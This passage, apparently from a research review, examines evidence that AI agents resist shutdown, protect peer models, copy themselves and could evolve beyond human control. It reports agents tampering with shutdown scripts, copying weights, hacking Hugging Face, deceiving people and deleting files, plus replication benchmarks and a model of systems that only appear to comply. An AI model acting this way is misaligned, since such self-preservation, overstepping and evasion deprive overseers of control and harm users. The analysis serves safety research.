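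A different team at Google DeepMind came close to testing this. According to Fortune (2026), it found that sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, and that companies' real prompts almost never do. This suggests that the high rates of 2025 are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would encounter the behaviour. The finding is less reassuring about the unusual user who tells an agent to succeed at any cost, since that instruction does stress the goal's importance.

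Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* reports a more basic objection, close to Heylighen's, from the psychologist Peter Marshall. A rabbit running from a fox is also constantly working to keep its body alive. A model that edits a shutdown script does nothing comparable, so the resemblance between the two acts doesn't show that continuing to run matters to the model. This is a good reason not to speak of a survival instinct, but it makes little difference to the operator, because the shutdown has failed either way.

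### Protecting other systems

In 2026, two groups tested whether models would protect other AI systems. These experiments are useful because a model that saves another system does not appear to be saving itself.

Researchers from Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to another model being shut down if they completed it. All seven acted to protect the other model in at least some cases, according to Fortune (2026). *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Yang) reports that such models inflated the other system's scores, tampered with the shutdown mechanism and copied that system's weights elsewhere, often without any explicit incentive. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of runs when it had a history of good relations with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour was the most extreme overall.

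The goal of finishing the task cannot easily explain why the models protected the peer, since they had to work against the task to do so. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts contained no language stressing the importance of goals, which distinguishes the experiment from the earlier blackmail scenarios. A tendency towards self-preservation doesn't explain this behaviour either, unless the model somehow counts the peer as part of itself.

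The researchers considered that models might have picked up human patterns of loyalty, be averse to harming other agents, or feel something like solidarity with other AI. The aversion to harm deserves more attention than it has received. Developers train chatbots to avoid hurting anyone, and a model that treats a friendly peer as someone who can be hurt may sabotage the peer's shutdown in a mistaken attempt to protect it. That would be a flaw in an otherwise useful trait, and developers could presumably correct it by teaching models when a shutdown harms nobody.

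The other experiment, by Thilo Hagendorff's team at the University of Stuttgart with researchers at Oxford, gave its agents even less of a task. As etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports, the team told groups of agents only to examine their surroundings, where they could discover that one of them was due to be shut down. Across 17 models, the agents sabotaged the shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The 38.3% refers to the shutdown of a partner, although Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026) describes agents sabotaging their own.

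The agents changed shutdown scripts or deleted important files, and some discussed how to avoid setting off warnings. *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, a Bulgarian news report, also says that the agents spoke of a right to self-defence, and that one called the shutdown attempted murder because it would destroy data tied to the partner's identity and memory. The researchers stress that none of this shows consciousness.

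The team's variations are more informative than the headline rate:

- Sabotage became more common with more agents and with a more final shutdown.
- An explicit ban reduced it without eliminating it.
- It was less common when the threatened agent was a stranger.
- It fell considerably when the surroundings presented shutdowns as routine.
- An unrelated task stopped it almost completely, but it returned when the task itself triggered the shutdown.

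Agents in the main condition had no task, which rules out the simplest version of the task explanation. But sabotage nearly disappeared when agents had something else to do, and that is just as hard to reconcile with a strong tendency to preserve AI systems, because such a tendency should not lapse whenever the agent is busy. The story explanation fits these results better. An agent that has nothing to do but look around, and then finds a plan to delete its partner, may reasonably conclude that the scene is about the plan. The story is also less dramatic when the shutdown is presented as routine, and less moving when the agent to be deleted is a stranger rather than a friend.

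Working agents nearly always have a task, so 38.3% probably overstates what a company would see. The exception is an agent used to supervise other agents and switch them off when they misbehave. Its task triggers the shutdown, and sabotage returned under that condition. Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher Hagendorff* reports that in September 2026 Hagendorff called efforts to align AI "extremely successful", except in systems of many agents that set and pursue their own goals.

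### Signs of a stable tendency

The best evidence for a stable tendency comes from *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether a model judges a proposed replacement consistently, whichever side of the comparison it is on. A consistent model would have a self-preservation rate of 0%, but most of the models tested had rates well above that. They were most biased when the successor was only slightly better, because a small advantage makes it easier to argue that the replacement isn't worth the trouble.

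A mild preference for continuing to operate would be expected to produce this sort of bias, since it could settle a close decision without overriding a clear one. The bias could also arise without such a preference, because chatbots readily argue for the position a prompt assigns them, and a model cast as the incumbent may defend the incumbent for that reason. Ability alone does not explain the bias, since one model that scored 83.4% on a test of difficult science questions largely avoided it.

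*Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested the effect of adding one of three emphases to the end of a prompt: the importance of the mission, the model's own value, or the priority of long-term interests. Each emphasis increased the share of risky choices in every model tested. A scenario that contains all three, as a good story about a threatened AI might, would produce a high rate of risky choices, but that rate alone would not identify which emphasis was responsible.

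Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies on whether each measures what it claims to measure, covers all of it, and has results that hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last criterion. They judge the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. They note that they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results over null results. But the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to test realistically without unacceptable risk, so the evidence could remain weak even if the danger grew.

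### The incidents of 2026

Uuk and colleagues cover systems up to mid-2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models in the best-known shutdown tests. The difference between Grok 3 and Grok 4 suggests that a rate measured on Grok 4 or Claude Opus 4 is poor evidence about their successors. The newer models have drawn attention mainly for exceeding their limits during tests of their hacking ability, where nobody was threatening to replace them.

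The most serious case is the break-in at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. The agents in OpenAI's test were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that justified continuing the attack by pointing out that its peers were already taking part.

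At the time, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI von OpenAI hackt sich selbstständig in fremde Software* (2026) reported that OpenAI's software had hacked into other software to cheat on a test. In August, after examining the agents' behaviour and reasoning, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by an effort to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less by an attempt to steal the answers. Nothing in this main finding suggests that the agents were trying to preserve themselves.

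This fits the task explanation well, if the agents had come to treat a good score as their task. It also shows that some failures of control have little to do with a survival motive. The agents attacked another company and coordinated in ways that OpenAI had not allowed, and for a week OpenAI did not know the attack was its own, so it could hardly try to stop it. The incident is therefore weaker evidence of how the agents would have responded to a shutdown. OpenAI later paused part of its training, but an attempted shutdown during the attack would have provided much better evidence about self-preservation.

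Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes more cases, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026. Agents based on models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions online during a safety evaluation, and some had deceived people. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to try to compromise software that other people rely on. Copies of the model also coordinated with agents from other test runs. This coordination is relevant to persistence because information that remains after a run ends can influence later agents, even if every agent stops on time. But coordinating to achieve a test's goal is very different from trying to stay in existence.

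Swiss IT Magazine's *KI-Chatbots missachten zunehmend Anweisungen der Nutzer* reports that the think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience used posts on X to collect nearly 700 cases in which chatbots and agents disregarded instructions, evaded safeguards or deceived people. The number of cases rose fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026. Some agents had deleted emails and files without permission. When a user forbade an agent called Rathbun to do something, it responded by publishing a blog post that accused him of insecurity. The increase in cases partly reflects growing use of agents, and users are more likely to post about a spectacular failure than about an agent that did as it was told. These cases are evidence of disobedience in ordinary use, but most have no obvious connection with survival.

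### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Most of the experiments so far changed several things at once. Anthropic's emails combined a threat to the model with a dramatic plot, and Google DeepMind's clearest instructions both specified the task's priority and made the scene less mysterious. An experiment could separate the three explanations by varying what happens to the task independently of the wording.

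Suppose an agent is repairing a set of programs when it learns that its operator will delete it and install another model. In half of the runs, the new model will finish the repairs sooner than the agent could. In the other half, the operator will abandon them. The notice is either a dry entry in a maintenance schedule or an emotional message that says the agent will never run again, with the same facts in both. The agent can block the deletion, and the explanations then predict different patterns:

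| Fate of the task and wording of the notice | Finishing the task | Continuing a story | Stable tendency to persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model finishes it, dry notice | Accepts | Accepts | Resists |
| New model finishes it, emotional notice | Accepts | Resists | Resists |
| Operator abandons it, dry notice | Resists | Accepts | Resists |
| Operator abandons it, emotional notice | Resists | Resists | Resists |

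Real results would be less tidy. If the agent resisted in 1%, 6%, 30% and 41% of runs, in the order of the table, abandoning the task would have raised the rate by an average of 32 percentage points, and the emotional notice by 8. A tendency that depends on neither could account for resistance in at most 1% of runs. A rate of that size could be detected with 1,000 runs in each condition.

They would need to count actions, such as blocking the deletion, separately from complaints and from curiosity about the script. They should also include runs in which the operator deletes an unrelated program, because an agent that interferes with any deletion isn't protecting itself. To test the story explanation further, they could borrow a method from Kirk, Souly and colleagues, who tested four Claude models of 2026 at AISI in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. They gave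 the models opportunities for sabotage, and also placed them partway through work in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether they would continue it. A model that never blocks a deletion on its own, but continues when its record shows that it has already started, is probably continuing the story.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to deal with. The experimenters could build the runs from records of real deployments and tell some agents openly that they are in a test. If those agents resisted less than the others, they might be hiding a tendency, but they might also see no reason to protect a task that isn't real. The condition that combines the dry notice with a successor that finishes the work also helps separate these explanations, because an agent that cares only about the task has no reason to resist there, whether or not it has been told about the test. A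 difference between the two groups in that condition would be much more worrying than a difference in the other conditions.

The experiment would also need a model known to have the tendency, which developers can train. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on example answers to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving. Another model rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how far they argued or acted for their own preservation in 36 scenarios of up to eight turns each. In a conversation that scored 8, the model argued clearly for its continuation but neither refused nor deceived anyone. For a shutdown test, researchers would need to train a version that also acts on the preference. If that version accepted deletion in the first row of the table, the test could not detect a tendency to persist, and a result of zero for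 an ordinary model would be very weak evidence that it lacks the tendency.

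## Whether AI systems already reproduce and vary outside human control

Selection could favour AI systems that persist, even if no current model has persistence as a goal. The systems would have to copy themselves, vary and pass on their differences without people controlling the copying. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear that AI is approaching this point, while Boudry thinks that people still control its breeding. Researchers have demonstrated copying, variation and heredity, but mostly in different systems. The agents that copied themselves made exact copies, and the agents that varied did so in experiments where people had set the rules for copying.

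### Self-copying in tests

The best-known evidence that AI systems can copy themselves comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) connected 32 language models to a simple agent program and told each to replicate itself. An attempt counted as a success if the copy ran separately from the original, had the same functions and answered a greeting. Each system had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once, although the figure is nine in one passage of the paper. The two best succeeded in 70% of trials. A model with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30%.

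Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. A system that can copy itself 10% of the time will fail all ten trials in about 35% of such tests, so some of the 21 systems that failed every trial may be able to copy themselves. The same group's first study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), tested two models, and eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* gives their success rates as 50% and 90%. The model that scored 90% scored no more than 70% in the larger study, but chance could explain the difference.

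The set-up made copying much easier than it would be outside the experiment. The researchers asked for the copy and supplied the credentials for a second computing environment on their own server. The agent could read the folder containing the model's weights, and nobody tried to stop it before the time limit. The result shows that these systems can install and start complicated software, including copies of themselves. It is much weaker evidence that they could escape from an operator who was guarding the weights.

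Pan and colleagues mainly used models with published weights, because an agent that relies on a company's server, such as OpenAI's, can't make an independent copy of itself. If the company switched off the server, the agent and its copy would both stop working. Anyone can download published weights, but the most capable commercial models would need to obtain their own weights before they could make an independent copy.

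In their July reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite the Fudan experiments as evidence of self-replication "without explicit prompting". They seem to mean an additional scenario in which a model read that its operators would permanently shut it down and install a newer version. The model copied itself to another server without an explicit instruction. However, the notice gave the old version's "self-replication risk" as the reason for the shutdown, and the researchers had told the model to "try to maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade, which a copy would achieve. They tested only one model in this scenario and present the result as an illustrative case.

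Two other experiments tested more directly whether agents copy themselves unasked. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gave agents ordinary work running online services and tested whether heavy demand or scarce resources led them to replicate. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 agents in realistic scenarios and found that the risk was widespread but depended strongly on context. These results need careful interpretation because a good administrator also starts extra copies of a service when demand rises. A copy is a problem if the agent had no authority to make it or if the copy keeps running after demand falls.

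### From a copy to a population

To establish a population, an AI system that copied itself would have to find somewhere to run, pay for it or take it without permission, and avoid removal long enough to copy itself again. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) included persistence in its definition of self-replication and found "significant obstacles" to it. The models had trouble keeping track of earlier information and making decisions in groups of agents.

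RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, tests separately whether models can obtain weights, obtain computing power, start a copy and keep it running. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but poorly at starting a copy and maintaining access to the machine it ran on.

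This rise doesn't mean that a model had a 60% chance of escaping. A system with a 60% chance at each of four stages and no retries would get through all four only about 13% of the time. A real system could try again, but each failure might alert someone. The tests also simulate some outside services, such as payment processors, and the UK AI Security Institute does not claim that a model that passes every part could replicate from start to finish. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and found no evidence of spontaneous attempts.

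That judgement covers models released up to October 2025. In the same report, the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, so newer models would probably do better on RepliBench too. Müller and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper, *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*, as showing that models can copy themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. This would answer the objection that the researchers gave the Fudan agents their credentials, but it would leave open how long the copies could last on a network whose owners were looking for them. Müller and colleagues also say that such copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

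### How traits pass from one system to another

A computer normally copies a file of weights without error, so a model that copied itself a thousand times would produce a thousand identical models, and selection would have no differences to act on. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* explains how the mathematician John von Neumann's theoretical self-copying machine could evolve. The machine builds its offspring from a blueprint and passes the blueprint on to them. The offspring inherit random changes to parts that aren't needed for copying, but damage to the parts that do the copying can leave them unable to reproduce.

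AI systems vary mainly because somebody changes them on purpose. There are several ways to do this, and they pass on different things:

| Route | What the new system inherits | Who usually makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples | The original weights, somewhat altered | A developer, or anyone with an open model |
| Distillation, or training one model on another's answers | Habits and skills that the answers display | A developer |
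| Shared prompts | Written instructions | Users and developers |
| Agent memories | Facts and procedures from earlier tasks | Often the agent itself |

A model can inherit traits from models made by two different companies. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the 32 models in the Fudan study, began as Meta's Llama, which DeepSeek then trained on answers from its own R1 model. It therefore inherited weights from Meta and ways of reasoning from DeepSeek. A harmful behaviour could spread through either the weights or the training answers, but both routes require somebody to start a training run.

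An AI agent's prompts and memories can change without retraining the model. They are part of the agent's harness, the software that controls what information the model receives and which tools it can use. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes agents that build up experience in the harness while the model's weights remain fixed. Its method evaluates each proposed change before adopting it, partly to stop new lessons from displacing old ones. In *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026), an agent finishes each task by revising the stored lessons it used. If a lesson was too general, the agent can narrow it so that it doesn't mislead the agent again.

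An agent that revises its own notes is learning, and the notes become a form of heredity when another agent starts work with them. *Prime Agent* (2026) allows this on a small scale, because a user or agent can make an entry available to later sessions. The records of its work can also serve as training data for later models, so a habit could pass from an agent's notes into a new model's weights. But the system keeps earlier versions of its entries, so an operator can restore them if a change turns out badly.

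### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Boudry and the PNAS article interpret so differently, combines inheritance and variation with repeated selection. It takes its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Since such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. They began with one coding agent and repeated these steps 80 times:

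1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents. A high score makes an agent more likely to become a parent, and having many offspring already makes it less likely.
2. The parent examines the record of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
3. It writes the improvement into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on programming problems, with more problems for agents that do well.
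5. The new agent enters the archive if it works and can still edit code. Otherwise the program discards it.

The last step removes agents that can no longer edit code. These are the equivalent of von Neumann's sterile machines, since they cannot produce a successor however good they are at other tasks.

Over one run of about two weeks, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The improvements were fairly ordinary, such as better tools for editing files and making several attempts before choosing a solution. Such improvements to the harness can also keep working after the model is replaced. The agent had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same newer model.

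Zhang and colleagues set the fitness test by choosing the programming problems and writing the rule for picking parents, which the agents could not change. They kept the underlying models fixed and ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit. Unlike natural selection, the rule also makes an agent less likely to be picked the more offspring it already has. Suppose an agent's chance of being picked were proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of offspring. An agent with a score of 50% and nine offspring would get 0.05, while an agent with a score of 30% and no offspring would get 0.30 and be six times as likely to be picked.

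Boudry is therefore right to call this breeding. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the tests leave out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify unwanted behaviour over successive generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents. They have released the code, though, so others can run the loop with a different test and fewer precautions.

Other systems put more of the process under the agents' control. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems called Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs, a measure closer to biological fitness than a single test score. These systems differ in how new agents arise and how the search proceeds,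 but their agents still have to do well on someone's test to spread. An ecosystem scenario would begin only when agents could spread without doing so.

### What Tierra showed

Tom Ray's Tierra removed the test. Ray wrote its first self-copying program, which was 80 instructions long, and put it into a simulated computer that introduced random errors. When memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly older ones and ones that had made mistakes. A program became common simply by copying itself before it was deleted.

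This favoured short programs, which took less time to copy. One parasite was only 45 instructions long because it had lost its copying instructions and ran those of a neighbour. If copying time is proportional to length, it could produce about 1.8 copies in the time its host needed for one. But it needed hosts nearby, and as parasites became common they ran short of them. Hosts that the parasites could not exploit did better than the rest, which drove an arms race in which some hosts came to take processor time from their parasites.

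For any of this to happen, Ray had to give the programs a working method of copying themselves, a source of variation and a place to run. The programs could not spread to other computers because their instructions worked only on the simulated one. A language model that escaped would have more opportunities to exploit, but it would have to find its own computing power, and most random changes to its weights would do nothing useful.

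### How far malware is a fair comparison

Unlike Tierra, computer viruses and worms have spread across real networks for decades. They show that a program needs no intelligence to copy itself onto people's machines against their wishes, and that its author can lose control of it. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that copied itself far more often than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. The worm had not evolved, and better breeding would not have helped anyone control it after its release.

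Comparing AI systems to worms makes copying look too easy, because models are much larger. A worm may be smaller than a photograph, whereas a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and runs well only on expensive hardware, whose owner is likely to notice someone else using it. An agent could avoid these problems by copying only its harness and relying on a company's model. Each copy would then be almost as small as ordinary malware, but the company could disable them all by closing the accounts they used.

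When defenders block a piece of malware, a person usually has to write a new version, and that person works at a human pace and can be arrested. An AI agent could do some of that work. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its first RepliBench results that models could write self-spreading programs, although it did not consider the models a credible threat of self-replication at the time. If agents could also repair copies that defenders had blocked, the long record of containing malware would be much weaker evidence that self-replicating AI could be contained.

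### Measuring how close a system is

To act before an AI system escapes human control, regulators need a way to recognise that it could. Rana and Singh, of the Indian Council of Medical Research, propose assessing a system's "evolvability" as well as its abilities. They ask whether the whole system, including its memories and tools, contains a working evolutionary loop. Their assessment covers five properties: copying, lasting traits that can be inherited, ways of changing those traits, selection pressures, and access to the outside world.

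Continual Harness is a 2026 agent system that rewrites parts of itself while it works. *Adaptive Auto-Harness* (2026) describes it as alternating between action and refinement. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports on a version that plays the games of ARC-AGI-3, which test whether an agent can work out the rules by playing. A separate model call, the Refiner, rereads the record of play and updates the agent's instructions, memories, saved skills and helper agents without restarting the run. Across 25 games, 62% of the agent's actions came from saved skills.

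Applying the five properties to this version gives a mixed result:

| Property | Continual Harness playing games | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying without human help | It creates helper agents within a run, which are not independent copies of the whole system | Not in the full sense |
| Inherited traits | Skills and memories last through the run and influence later play | Partly |
| Variation | The Refiner rewrites all four editable parts | Yes |
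| Selection pressure | Success in the games influences which routines the agent keeps, but people chose the games | Yes, under human control |
| Access to the outside world | It acts within the games | Very limited |

The system can change itself quickly, but it is still a single agent getting better at a task. A small change in deployment could alter the result. If new agents started with the skills of the most successful old ones, as *Prime Agent*'s shared entries would permit, the answer in the second row would become a clear yes. If an agent could also rent servers and start new agents without asking, all five properties would be present. Neither change would require a better underlying model, and a test of the model alone would miss both.

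Rana and Singh would also attach conditions to release. Agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers would have to keep records of each system's ancestry and be able to revoke its variants. Independent logs would cover risky actions, and agents would be tested to confirm that they still accept shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. The rules are sensible, and most are easy to check, but they are yes-or-no conditions, and the proposal sets no thresholds for the properties they cover. For example, almost any commercial chatbot is under some selection pressure, since companies keep the versions that sell.

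Evolvability is also hard to assess because the word has several meanings. *Early usage and meaning of evolvability* (Crother and Murray, 2019) traces it to 1931, when it meant simply the ability to evolve. Biologists have since used it for the rate and quality of evolution as well, so a system could score high on one meaning and low on another. Evolvability can also change over time. In the simulations in *Evolvability Is Inevitable* (Lehman and Stanley, 2013), it increased without any pressure to outcompete others, because lineages that varied easily came to occupy more of the possible forms. The models were simple, but their results are a reason to repeat an assessment after a system is released.

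It would help to know how many lasting copies a system makes without approval, on average, before people remove it. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections. If a rogue agent has a 5% chance each day of making a working copy and people have a 10% chance each day of removing it, it will last ten days on average and leave 0.5 copies, so its line will die out. If people have only a 2% chance each day of removing it, it will last 50 days on average and leave 2.5 copies, and the population will grow until it runs out of computers to run on or people get better at removing it.

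The number is zero for an agent like Continual Harness as long as it makes no independent copies. Nobody can calculate it from the Fudan experiments, because the researchers deleted the original and its copy after each trial. To estimate it, they would have to let copies run on an isolated network while a second team tried to find and remove them.

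## Whether human selection keeps AI systems beneficial

Human selection can keep AI systems beneficial only if people can tell which systems help them and a system that loses human support loses ground to its rivals. Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model to find out how well both conditions must hold.

The individuals in the model are instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a reference model. Instances with the same inherited policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. An aligned instance uses part of its resources to provide a service to people, for example in public health. A self-directed instance uses all its resources to make more copies. Neither label implies anything about what an instance wants. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. In a normal generation, self-directed instances leave more copies because they use no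 resources on services to people.

General benefits to people don't make up for this. If aligned instances make a country richer and it builds more data centres, self-directed instances can run in them too. An aligned lineage gains on its rivals only if people give its instances something they don't give to others. In the model, this is mainly help after a shared failure. Instances of one lineage depend on the same weights and infrastructure, so a corrupted file or a power shortage can disable all of them at once. People then choose which instances to restore, preferring those that have helped them.

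### Alignment as insurance

Suppose a shared failure occurs in one generation out of ten, and instances leave the following numbers of copies:

| | Normal generation (probability 0.9) | Shared failure (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | 1.5 | 1 |
| Self-directed instance | 2 | 0.05 |

Self-directed instances leave more copies on average than aligned ones, 1.805 against 1.45. But growth compounds, and a failure hits the whole lineage at once. Over ten generations with one failure, an entirely self-directed lineage grows by a factor of 2⁹ × 0.05, or about 26, and an entirely aligned one by 1.5⁹ × 1, or about 38. A lineage with 35% aligned instances grows by a factor of about 86.

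In the long run, the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth outnumbers the others. If a share f of its instances is aligned, this average is

G(f) = 0.9 ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 ln(0.05 + 0.95f)

It peaks at about 0.445, when f ≈ 0.353. An entirely self-directed lineage gets 0.324, and an entirely aligned one gets 0.365. Selection therefore favours a lineage that mostly copies itself but includes enough aligned instances to rebuild after a failure.

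Lo and Zhao give a general formula for the best share when restoration is the only help people offer:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

Here p is the probability of a shared failure and c is the fraction of its resources that an aligned instance gives up. People restore an aligned instance with probability s, which must be above 0.5, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. After a failure, an instance leaves h_A copies without people's help, and h_H more if people restore it. If f* is negative it is set to 0, and if it is above 1 it is set to 1. In the example, p = 0.1, c = 0.25, s = 1, h_H = 0.95 and h_A = 0.05, so f* = 0.4 − 0 − 0.047 = 0.353, as before.

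### How accurate and how necessary people must be

The example assumes that people never restore the wrong instance. If they make mistakes, the share of aligned instances that selection favours falls quickly:

| Accuracy of restoration (s) | Best share of aligned instances |
|---|---|
| 100% | 35% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 80% | 2% |
| 79% or less | 0% |

Even if people choose correctly 80% of the time, a self-directed instance has a one-in-five chance of being restored without having given anything up. At those odds, alignment is only just worth what an instance gives up for it.

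Alignment also persists only if the lineage depends enough on human help. If self-directed instances leave 0.5 copies after a failure instead of 0.05, while aligned ones still leave 1, the best share of aligned instances is 0. In the formula, h_A/h_H has risen to 1, well above the limit of about 0.44 for this example. Alignment disappears once self-directed instances can recover to about 0.31 copies. A lineage can therefore stop benefiting people while human help still more than triples the number of copies an instance leaves after a failure.

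A lineage could become less dependent by investing in its own backups. In the example, an aligned instance gives up a quarter of its normal copies and gets 0.95 extra copies after a failure. If spending the same quarter on backups yielded more than 0.95, selection would favour backups and no alignment at all. The switch would be abrupt, because selection would favour putting all of the quarter into whichever use yielded more copies.

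Dependence can also weaken without new technology. If people can do only a fixed amount of restoration, each instance receives less as the AI population grows. In the example, alignment disappears when the population reaches about 8.4 times its original size. It would not return permanently, because even an entirely self-directed lineage grows without human help, at an average of 0.324 per generation.

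People may also stop checking how AI systems behave, because checking takes time and money and those who don't check benefit too. Lo and Zhao treat careful checking as a heritable human trait, and find that it dies out if everyone shares equally in the benefits. This is an odd way to describe companies and governments, which can change a policy in weeks and pay for inspections out of fees or taxes. But the free-rider problem is real, because a company that evaluates its systems thoroughly bears the whole expense, while its competitors also gain from a safer population of AI systems.

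#### Assumptions about copies

The mixture of aligned and self-directed instances assumes that copies of the same system act independently. Lo and Zhao also consider the case where all instances of a lineage act alike within each generation. A lineage then cannot spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none. In the example, full alignment would be favoured, by 0.365 to 0.324. But if self-directed instances recovered to 0.1 copies instead of 0.05, self-direction would be favoured, by 0.394 to 0.365. With independent copies, the same change would only reduce the best share from 35% to 30%. Copies of one language model often respond alike to the same situation, so real lineages may be closer to the all-or-nothing case.

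The model also assumes that people judge AI instances one at a time. After a data-centre failure, a company would more likely restart its whole service from a backup than revive only the copies that had behaved well. Human preferences would then mostly affect which companies' models recover, and a self-directed copy could survive because its lineage had a good record.

### Rewards in normal times

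Lo and Zhao's result is much more favourable to human selection when people also reward aligned instances in normal times. Customers do this by paying for good service, and developers do it by running more copies of whatever customers choose. If the extra reward makes up for what an instance loses by being aligned, selection favours full alignment, even for a lineage that could recover from every failure by itself.

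In the example, an aligned instance leaves 0.5 fewer copies than a self-directed one in a normal generation. If people always reward the right instances, a reward of 0.5 copies makes up the difference. At 90% accuracy, self-directed instances collect the reward a tenth of the time, so it has to be 0.625 copies. At 60% accuracy, it has to be 2.5 copies, which is more than a self-directed instance normally leaves in total.

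Boudry and Friederich expect the market to work roughly this way, and the mathematics supports them as long as people can recognise good behaviour and have something the AI systems need. A lineage that could obtain its own chips and electricity would need the reward much less.

### Whether some alignment is enough

Selection can favour some alignment but too little for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned activity increases human population growth, self-directed activity reduces it, and both effects grow as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the two effects are equally strong and can grow without limit, more than half of all AI activity must be aligned for people to survive. The 35% in the example would then lead to human extinction, provided the AI population can also outgrow the human population without human help. If the effect of aligned activity is twice as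 strong as that of self-directed activity, the threshold falls to a third, and people narrowly survive at 35%.

The model includes the harm as an assumption, without an explanation. An instance that only copies itself might use up electricity and land that people need, or it might be a minor nuisance. Nobody has measured either effect on human population growth.

People's ability to restore AI systems may depend on how many people there are. Lo and Zhao simulated this case 1,000 times from the same starting point, and in 52% of the runs alignment rose above the necessary level within ten human generations. The outcome depended on chance failures. In one run where people prospered, five shared failures in the first human generation slowed the growth of AI while human numbers and restoration capacity increased. In a run where people died out, that generation had only one shared failure. But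 if AI lineages cannot recover from a failure at all without people, the human population in the model never dies out, because AI collapses as people become scarce. Dependence on people therefore protects them from extinction in the model, although it does not make the machines kinder, as Butler had hoped it would.

Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of values for the four main quantities. Without rewards in normal times, alignment was sufficient in 2.4% of them. With a reward worth 20% of an instance's normal yield, it was sufficient in 36.4%. When they shifted all four ranges in people's favour, without adding the reward, it was sufficient in 99.7%. They chose the ranges for illustration, so the percentages are not probabilities of survival, but they show how much the answer depends on numbers nobody knows.

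### Strong penalties

People can also punish self-direction by refusing to deploy or fund a system. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under such a policy. One is openly self-directed. A compliant type really does help people, which costs it 10% of its copies. A third type only appears to help, at a cost of 15%, and a fourth pays 20% to copy itself outside human control. Evaluators misjudge the first two types 10% of the time, but the other two always avoid the penalty. The table shows how many copies each leaves, as a share of what an unpunished self-directed system would leave:

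| Share of copies that people deny to systems they judge self-directed | Self-directed | Compliant | Appears to comply | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

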